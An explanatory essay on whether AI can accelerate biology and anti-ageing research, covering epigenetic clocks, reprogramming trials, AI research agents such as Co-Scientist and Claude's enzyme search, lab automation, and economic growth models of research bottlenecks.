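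A clock of this kind is trained to predict chronological age. A perfect one would give the same answer for every 50-year-old, whether they ran marathons or were dying of heart failure, so it would contain no information about their health. Researchers in Australia found signs of this in 2019. As they trained clocks on more samples, up to about 13,000, the clocks predicted age more accurately, but the link between age acceleration and death weakened.

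A tag can also change with age without doing any harm, so a drug might reset such tags without affecting the causes of death. A drug might also prevent heart attacks without changing the tags. In blood, infections can alter the tag measurements because they change the mix of cell types, and each type has its own pattern of tags.

Newer clocks avoid part of the problem because they are trained on health instead of age. Researchers trained GrimAge to predict how long people would live, and DunedinPACE to predict how fast 19 measures of health, such as blood pressure and kidney function, had worsened over 20 years in about 1,000 New Zealanders of the same age. But these clocks can give different results for the same treatment. In a US trial, researchers assigned 220 people to eat normally or cut their calories for two years. DunedinPACE showed ageing slowing by 2% to 3% in those who cut calories,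 while GrimAge showed no effect. The trial was far too small and short to show which result better reflected the effect on survival.

Small changes in a clock are almost impossible to check against deaths. In a Swiss-led trial reported in 2025, omega-3 supplements slowed several clocks by about three to four months over three years. An earlier US trial had given omega-3 to half of its 26,000 participants for about five years and found no reduction in deaths. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because being biologically three months younger should cut the risk of death by only about 2%. By the formula, confirming an effect that small would take about 67,000 deaths, and the US trial had fewer than 1,000.

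To accept a clock as a surrogate endpoint, regulators would want evidence from many trials that measured both the clock and survival. Each trial would provide one point for a line such as

reduction in death rate = a + b × slowing of the clock

If a surrogate is good, the points for several different kinds of drug will lie close to the line, and the intercept *a* will be near zero. Regulators accepted bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis after seeing this kind of evidence. Such evidence hardly exists for ageing, because no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people.

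Researchers could start with stored blood from old trials of drugs that saved lives, such as statins. At an assumed $250 per sample, measuring 10,000 people before and after treatment would cost $5 million and could take months instead of years. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because a clock that responds to statins might not respond properly to a drug that works differently.

### Turning cells back

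The most heavily funded approach to rejuvenation began with a laboratory experiment. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, of Kyoto University, turned adult mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells. They had used computer databases of genes to help choose 24 candidates, which can form nearly 17 million combinations. To avoid testing every combination, they added all 24 genes at once, then left out one at a time to see which were necessary. These experiments showed that four genes were enough.

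A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised type and can start a tumour. In partial reprogramming, scientists switch the reprogramming genes on only briefly, hoping to make a cell younger without changing its type. In 2016 Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte's group, then at the Salk Institute in California, reported that treated mice with a premature-ageing disease lived 30% longer. Max (2026), in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, describes the rush of investment that followed, including $3 billion for Altos Labs, where Belmonte now works.

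Reprogramming usually succeeds in fewer than 1% of cells, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI*. In 2025 OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported that they had used a small language model, trained largely on protein sequences, to redesign two of Yamanaka's four proteins. The model proposed changes to more than 100 amino acids at a time, whereas protein engineers usually change a few. In human cells in a dish, the best new versions made certain stem-cell marker genes more than 50 times as active as the natural proteins did. The researchers saw improvements in cells from several donors and with different delivery methods.

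This was a success in protein design, but as Mentat's *The model rewrote a third of the protein* points out, 50-fold higher marker activity doesn't mean that 50 times as many cells were reprogrammed. The experiments also didn't show that any living animal became healthier or lived longer. They aimed to turn cells fully into stem cells, which a treatment inside the body has to avoid, so more powerful proteins might be more dangerous there. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, invested $180 million in Retro.

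### The first people treated

Partial reprogramming reached a human patient in April 2026, when a doctor in California injected a gene therapy called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. The disease destroys the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain, and these don't grow back. A harmless virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into the cells, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, which he does for eight weeks. David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard had reported in 2020 that the three genes restored some vision in mice.

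In October, Life Biosciences (2026), the company running the trial, announced results for the first three glaucoma patients. After eight weeks, none had had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board allowed the company to triple the dose. In two of the three patients, at least 28% of the points in a visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels. A 4-decibel improvement means that the patient can detect light about 2.5 times fainter at that point.

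Those two improvements are weak evidence that the treatment works, because the patients knew they were getting it, there was no placebo group, and scores on this test vary a lot from day to day in damaged parts of the eye. The trial mainly tests safety. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that about 18 patients are planned, and The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss* reports that the main results are expected in May 2027. Cancer could take much longer to appear, and the trial may last up to five years. The eye is a sensible place to start because, as Matt Kaeberlein, who runs a longevity medicine company, told Ledford (2026) in *World-first*, "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high".

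A good result would help people with glaucoma, but it wouldn't show that reprogramming lengthens life. An epigenetic clock couldn't show this either, because reprogramming works by changing the same tags that the clock measures. Belmonte told Max that it might be 30 years before doctors can reverse any of the main features of ageing. Sinclair hopes for medicines that reverse some aspects of ageing within 20 years.

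Sinclair's laboratory is also developing SL-100, a mixture of chemicals meant to rejuvenate the whole body. According to Griffin, the group reported in October 2026 that the mixture lengthened average lifespan by 25% in mice bred to age very fast. Studies in such mice take less time, but the mice may be a poor guide to normal ageing. Median lifespan rose by 15%, but this could have been due to chance, and the study was small, unfinished and unpublished. Sinclair's team plans to test an oral mixture in people as part of the XPrize Healthspan competition. The competition will judge treatments after a year by muscle strength, thinking and immune function, rather than by lifespan.

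## AI systems that plan and carry out biological research

For most of the history of computing in biology, a person decided what to calculate and what the answer meant. People who expect rapid progress say that AI can now make these decisions too. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks readers to think of AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, not as a better way to analyse data.

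If he is right, some of the historical record matters less. Hodgkin and Huxley spent only weeks calculating, so a faster calculator could hardly have helped them. A system that also chose experiments and interpreted results would have affected far more of their work. Perutz knew that heavy atoms had solved the structures of small molecules, but for a long time he assumed that one such atom would make no visible difference in a protein. If a colleague had worked out the size of the effect earlier, it might have saved him years.

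Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies added both researchers and computers but still developed fewer drugs per dollar spent. AI systems working as researchers would therefore have to choose better targets and tests, not just add to the number of researchers. They would also have to wait for mice to age and for patients in a trial to recover or die.

### How a research agent works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as search engines and data-analysis software. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a group of agents that covers most of a biology project, described in *Robin* (2025). The researchers asked it for new treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. It worked like this:

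1. The system turned the request into questions, searched the literature and summarised what it found. This step is very fast. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a FutureHouse program that writes an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for a human editor.
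2. It proposed a way to attack the disease, which was to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and a laboratory test to measure this.
3. It listed drugs that might have the effect, and a language model ranked them by comparing two at a time.
4. People tested the top candidates on cells in a dish.
5. Another agent analysed the measurements. One of the drugs, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, looked promising, so the system suggested similar drugs for a second round.

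The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. According to *Robin*, nobody had previously suggested treating dry macular degeneration with ROCK inhibitors on the grounds that they affect debris, although others had suggested them for the wet form of the disease. The idea was therefore a modest extension of existing work.

The people who built the system also reported the result. Their data-analysis agent needed carefully written instructions from experts to be reliable. The experiments don't show that ripasudil protects anyone's sight. Showing that would take a trial in patients, whose vision usually declines over years.

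### Whether the ideas are good, and whether they are new

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), uses more computing to develop hypotheses. Its agents generate and criticise them, then compare them in a tournament. Each hypothesis has a rating, like a chess player's, that rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. A hypothesis rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons. The system then combines and rewrites the best hypotheses and runs more rounds.

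Google reports that the hypotheses keep improving as the system uses more computing, but this is based on a language model's ratings, which are useful only if they predict laboratory results. If the correlation between ratings and laboratory results were 0.2, then by the earlier calculation for drug candidates, the top-rated of 100 hypotheses would be on average 0.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the top-rated of 10,000 only 0.77.

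Scientists have tested some of the proposals. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. This is a weak test, because many compounds that work on cancer cell lines fail in patients. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used the system to look for drugs against liver scarring. Two of its three suggestions worked in lab-grown liver tissue, but neither of the two drugs he chose himself did. Five drugs are too few for a meaningful comparison, and researchers had already reported that one of the successful types of drug reduces scarring.

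A third test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria and can help make them resistant to antibiotics. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how these pieces spread, and hadn't yet published the answer. In two days Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first, which was that the pieces take tails from different viruses and can therefore enter different bacteria. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. But the system had received a paper his group published in 2023, which already showed that the pieces use virus tails. Co-Scientist added the last step in the reasoning but didn't do the experiments that proved the answer.

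### The enzyme dispute

A more serious dispute over originality followed Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), published on 23 September. The company asked its model Claude to search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, examined about 3,500 of them more closely, and picked the 20 most interesting.

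Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' search covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The Claude agents processed about 210 million tokens (short pieces of text), or about one for every nine clusters, so Claude can't have read most of the data. Ordinary search programs must have done most of the filtering, with Claude running them and inspecting some of what was left.

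One AI agent found a row of repeated DNA units in viruses that infect bacteria. Each unit is about 200 bases long, and the row sits beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene of unknown function. The gene-editing tool CRISPR also began with the discovery of odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce separate short RNAs when the virus infects a cell, but they don't yet know what the system does.

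The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the repeats and the neighbouring gene as parts of a system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

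Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system. The group had worked on it for four years and had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The shared material included drafts of Mestre's dissertation. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took the work. He says information from his group may have reached the model in training, or Anthropic's scientists may have guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more likely.

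Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' conversations, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Yoon and colleagues point to records of the session, in which Claude identified the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how the model found the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that something in its training made the pattern seem more interesting. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model it had finished training before Mestre's group shared anything. If that model also picked out the repeats, leaked information would be an unlikely explanation.

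Such a test wouldn't show how much the scientists contributed. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The scientists also chose what to search for, and bacterial reverse transcriptases were a promising choice because many are already known to work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded nearby.

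The preprint had not been peer reviewed when these reports appeared. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the finding "genuinely intriguing", in remarks that Anthropic released. If Mestre is right, his work supports the claim that the system is real but means that Claude did not find it first. The 21 hours aren't comparable with his group's four years, because most of the work of studying a new system comes after the point where Claude's search ended.

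### Robots and hands

Robots can already do most of the handwork in some experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted a cheaper way to make protein without living cells, in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured the protein, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less than with the best published recipe. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

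The companies judged their own result, and they optimised the recipe for only one protein. The protein glows, so a machine can quickly measure exactly what the researchers wanted to improve. Brute force works well with a test this cheap, fast and valid. Showing how much the language model contributed would require a comparison with an ordinary optimisation program given the same number of attempts.

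Reports of large robotic speed-ups often count the experiments completed, not how long each one takes. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a chemistry robot that did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person who needs half a day for each. But the robot handled 16 samples at once, so it completed 43 batches, or one every 4.5 hours, which is roughly as long as the person takes for one experiment. The robot did more because it worked in parallel and through the night, which helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

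Waiting for supplies also slows research. In one AI-guided protein engineering project, the researchers estimated that continuous operation could finish the work in one to two weeks, but it took six months, including time spent waiting for deliveries.

Most biology laboratories don't have a robot that can do whatever the next experiment requires. In the CNN article that Scripps News republished, Yuval Elani, of Imperial College London, says that robots aren't close to doing the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" a good student manages almost by instinct. People will therefore keep doing much of this work, and it isn't clear how much a chatbot can help them learn it.

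*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial's purpose was to study the risk that AI could help untrained people misuse biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks without human guidance. About half could use the internet but not AI, while the others could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

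| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Combining evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results. The AI group did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that written instructions leave out.

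The trial shows that access to a model that does well on biology tests doesn't quickly turn a novice into a competent experimenter. It can't rule out a useful benefit, because so few people finished. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from help with planning or analysis. Newer models may give better advice and be better at spotting mistakes in photographs or video. Only another trial could show whether this makes a difference in lab work.

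### How much of a project is thinking

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers how they spent their time on projects that ended in a major publication. The projects took 72 months on average. Hebenstreit's team classed about 52 of those months as "cognitive" work and the other 20 as carrying out experiments.

That overstates the time spent thinking, because the cognitive part includes ethics approval and publication, which are mostly waiting. In studies cited in the paper, ethics approval took 50 to 138 days, and publication took an average of 199 days from the preprint. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, while reviewers in another spent only about six hours on each round. If ten months were spent waiting for committees and journals, about 42 months, or nearly 60% of the project, went to reading, planning, analysis and writing. This is a rough estimate from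 eight people's recollections.

The table shows how much time AI could save on such a project. It assumes that a quarter of the experimental work can't be sped up because biological processes set its length, the same share as in an example by Hebenstreit and colleagues. In their most optimistic scenario, cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and the rest of the experimental work 25 times faster.

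| What changes | Project length | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 months | 1 |
| Thinking becomes 2 times faster | 51 months | 1.4 times |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 30 months | 2.4 times |
| Compressible laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster | 16 months | 4.5 times |
| Waiting for committees and journals also disappears | 6 months | 12 times |

AI that only did the thinking would therefore make this project a little more than twice as fast, which would still be a large improvement. An agent that chose better experiments could save more time, because fewer would fail or be unnecessary. It could also pursue many projects at once, if there were enough laboratories to test its ideas.

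Most of the eight researchers thought the optimistic speed-ups were too high for generating hypotheses, designing experiments and carrying them out. They found the speed-ups for paperwork and writing more plausible. All eight expected the time scientists need to adopt new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

The share of waiting that is due to biology also varies widely between projects. A test on bacteria may give a result overnight, whereas one of the eight researchers had studied the effect of a treatment after three months. In a study of mouse lifespan, nearly all the laboratory time is waiting, so an agent that planned the study instantly would hardly shorten it.

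## What growth models say about bottlenecks

The estimates for the average biomedical project, like Amdahl's formula, treat research as a fixed list of steps. But scientists with cheap computing can change the list, for instance by simulating first and doing fewer experiments. Economists' growth models allow for this. They describe research as a kind of production, with researchers, computers and laboratories as inputs and new ideas as the output. How much cheap computing raises output depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how well computing can replace the other inputs.

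### How research productivity has changed

The simplest model is

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity never changed, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied many industries, products and companies and found research productivity falling in almost all of them. Their 2017 working paper gives detailed estimates.

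The four economists measured research effort as the number of researchers that a field's spending could hire, using the average income of American men with a college degree as the wage. For chips, they used the growth rate from Moore's law, a steady 35% a year. Research effort by chip companies and their suppliers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so growth per researcher fell 18-fold. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Better computers helped engineers design chips during this period, which fits Kurzweil's argument that each generation of technology helps to build the next, but the industry still needed many more researchers to keep up the same pace.

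Bloom and colleagues measured drug research output by the number of new drugs approved each year rather than by percentage growth in that number, because it shows little trend. Research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, halving about every 11 years, and then partly recovered. The overall decline to 2014 was 3.5% a year, which implies a halving every 20 years, compared with every nine years in Eroom's law. Most of the difference comes from the recovery.

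For cancer and heart disease, they estimated progress as

years of life saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each of those deaths takes away 15 years of life, and the disease's death rate falls by 2%. That saves 0.25 × 15 × 0.02 = 0.075 years of life per person, or 75 years per 1,000 people. Spending figures for individual diseases are hard to find, so the economists measured research effort by counting either all publications about each disease or only those about clinical trials.

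| Field | Research effort | Research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold rise | 18-fold fall | −6.8% |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold rise | 5-fold fall | −3.5% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006, all publications | 3.5-fold rise | 1.2-fold fall | −0.6% |
| All cancers, trials only | 14-fold rise | 4.8-fold fall | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006, all publications | 5.9-fold rise | 8.2-fold fall | −6.8% |
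| Breast cancer, trials only | 16-fold rise | 23-fold fall | −10.1% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011, all publications | 5.1-fold rise | 5.3-fold fall | −3.7% |
| Heart disease, trials only | 24-fold rise | 25-fold fall | −7.2% |

The figures for diseases are less reliable than the one for chips. For cancer as a whole, the decline is either negligible or steep, depending on which publications are counted. The calculation also compares deaths in a given year with publications from the same period, although those deaths reflect research from a decade or two earlier. The cancer figures use survival five years after diagnosis, which screening can raise even if nobody lives longer. Screening for breast and prostate cancer became more common in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s, so it may have exaggerated progress in those years and therefore the decline that followed.

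Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, points out that in some periods a constant amount of medical research produced constant or growing gains. Bloom and colleagues themselves found that the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so it would be risky to assume the average decline will continue.

The OECD describes a more basic dispute over whether to expect constant percentage growth from a constant research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Measured by transistors added instead of percentage growth, output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. The objection to using percentage growth has less force in medicine, where the economists counted drugs and years of life rather than percentages.

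If the estimates are roughly right, medicine needs a growing research effort just to keep improving at its old pace. AI that could do a researcher's work might expand that effort much faster than universities can by training people, but it would also need experiments.

### How well computing can replace experiments

Suppose that research output Y depends on computing C and experiments X. Economists often use the function

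Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)X^r)^(1/r)

where a is the weight of computing and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), is easier to interpret. Suppose the price of computing falls by 10% relative to the price of experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory that spends its money efficiently will use only about 5% more computing per experiment. At an elasticity of 2, it will use about 20% more.

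The table shows research output when both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5) and the number of experiments stays fixed (X = 1). Output is 1 when C = 1.

| Elasticity | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000,000 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the function becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/C), which is Amdahl's formula for a project in which computing can speed up half the work. Even unlimited computing only doubles the output. This is more restrictive than logarithmic returns, where every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of output. At an elasticity of 2, a hundred times more computing gives 30 times the output, because calculation can replace experiments that researchers can't carry out in the laboratory.

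Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but its height depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 8 at 0.75 and 512 at 0.9, so a forecaster would need to know the elasticity fairly precisely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the economy as a whole. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for computing and experiments in biology. It would be hard to make one, because computing became cheaper for every laboratory at the same time, and methods improved over the same period.

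Biology probably has no single elasticity of substitution between computing and experiments. An AlphaFold prediction can often replace an experiment that would take months, but computing can't replace the wait for deaths in a trial that measures survival. The elasticity can also change over time. Computing was a poor substitute for X-ray crystallography until about 2020, when a new method made it a good one. But that method depended on half a century of earlier experiments, so counting only the experiments it replaces overstates how well computing can substitute for experiments.

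Laboratory budgets could provide a rough test. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share that goes on computing is

aC^r / (aC^r + (1 − a)X^r)

In the example, this share starts at 50%. After a tenfold increase in computing, it falls to 9% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to 76% if the elasticity is 2. If biologists spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it became cheaper, that would be some evidence that computing can replace experiments. A new use for computing could also raise their spending, so the test would work best over periods when methods changed little.

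### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. In their model, machines gradually take over the tasks involved in making goods and finding ideas, but one task is a poor substitute for another. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, growth remains limited by the sectors that are difficult to improve. Farming, for example, became vastly more productive, but food then became so cheap that farming shrank to a small part of rich economies. The three economists also found that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task, including research.

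Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 14% at an elasticity of 0.25, rise by 50% at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

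The formula can also be applied to the average biomedical project, in which thinking took nearly 60% of the time. If thinking also accounts for nearly 60% of the cost, unlimited thinking at no cost would multiply research output by 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.3, by 2.4 at 0.5 and by 14 at 0.75. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so the same AI could have a modest effect or a very large one.

Jones and Tonetti also used US data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. Within a given task, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did. But most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks. If companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even if machines had improved just as much. If biology is similar, the number of research steps computers can take over matters more than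 how much faster they become at the steps they already do.

They then simulated two futures. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, economic growth rises slowly, reaching 2.5% a year in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year in 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060. No real economy can do that, so the model must break down before then. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth in this second future eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

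These results depend on a shaky measurement of how many tasks companies had automated in the past. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The simulations also assume an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links very important.

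Charles Jones makes the same point with a simpler comparison in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive. The working-paper version adds that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) supports his conclusion, while noting that Jones expects AI to be transformative and to keep improving rapidly.

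*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which a singularity can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

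### How growth could explode

The case for explosive growth rests on AI workers that companies can manufacture. At present, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If machines could do all the work, a larger stock of machines would produce proportionally more, and part of that output could pay for further machines. The stock would then grow at the rate

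(share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − wear

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with 20% of output invested, each unit of capital producing 0.4 units of output a year, and 5% of capital wearing out each year, so the economy grows 3% a year. If better technology doubles the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. Progress in technology then makes the economy grow faster and faster, even if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

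Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed such arguments in 2023, asking whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody could yet be highly confident of it. They left open, among other questions, how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would limit production, both of which are especially important in medicine.

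Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argued the same year that such a transformation would be very hard. In their view, AI would have to master the hardest tasks in the economy, not just the ones that suit it, and even capable technology spreads slowly because companies, laws and habits have to change. AI has improved a great deal since then, but much of their argument still applies. For example, patients waiting for a trial to start still have to wait for the hospital to approve it, even if language models improve.

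In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. If computing were becoming a good substitute for other inputs, its share of the economy should be rising steeply, productivity growth should be accelerating, and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of machines rather than to workers. Most of his tests on US data were negative, and the few positive ones pointed to a singularity many decades away at the earliest. His data come from before the spread of large language models, so they don't show what will happen if AI starts to replace researchers, but anyone can repeat the tests with new data.

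### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks a similar question about what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much does more intelligence help if everything else stays the same? He compares it to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. The AI he has in mind is smarter than Nobel prize winners in most fields, runs in millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He lists five things that could still hold it back:

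- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
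- Physical laws can't be broken, however intelligent the AI is.

He nonetheless expects such AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in its first 5 to 10 years, and he makes the same forecast for neuroscience. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thought such AI was just a few years away.

His case depends on a small number of major discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR and cheap sequencing. He estimates that about one occurs each year and that together they account for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria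 since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so scientists could work on many at once.

This evidence has other explanations too. Researchers who make one major discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. The delay with CRISPR looks avoidable partly because biologists now know which odd repeats in bacterial DNA were worth studying. During those 25 years, they also did the experiments that showed what CRISPR does in bacteria and how its proteins cut DNA. A more intelligent researcher might have started those experiments sooner but would still have had to do them.

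The forecast also depends on how the major discoveries combine with the rest of biology. Suppose they account for half of all progress, and AI makes them ten times as frequent but speeds up nothing else. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress. If each half needs the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years would bring 18. Amodei assumes that everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries, so he expects more than 55.

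Some of his predictions for particular diseases go further than a compressed century would. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could reduce them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, they would fall by 87% in a century and take 148 years to fall by 95%. Bloom and colleagues' figures also suggest that past progress against cancer took a growing research effort, so a century of similar progress without AI is not guaranteed.

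Amodei expects bottlenecks to matter most at first. He argues that intelligence will over time find ways around many of them, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments or by making clinical trials more efficient. In the model above, AI would then increase the number of useful experiments or make computing a better substitute for them. The cell test for hepatitis C drugs shows that a bottleneck can be avoided this way. But finding a way around one can be slow, as scientists needed about ten years after identifying the virus to develop that test.

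Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One commenter in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that AI could become far more capable than the best human researchers and greatly expand the supply of computing, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will affect other sciences less than people imagine, because intelligence will no longer be what limits them. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The commenter is right that nobody has shown the bottlenecks to be permanent. But an AI would need to find a way round each important one, and might have to run slow experiments to check that it works.

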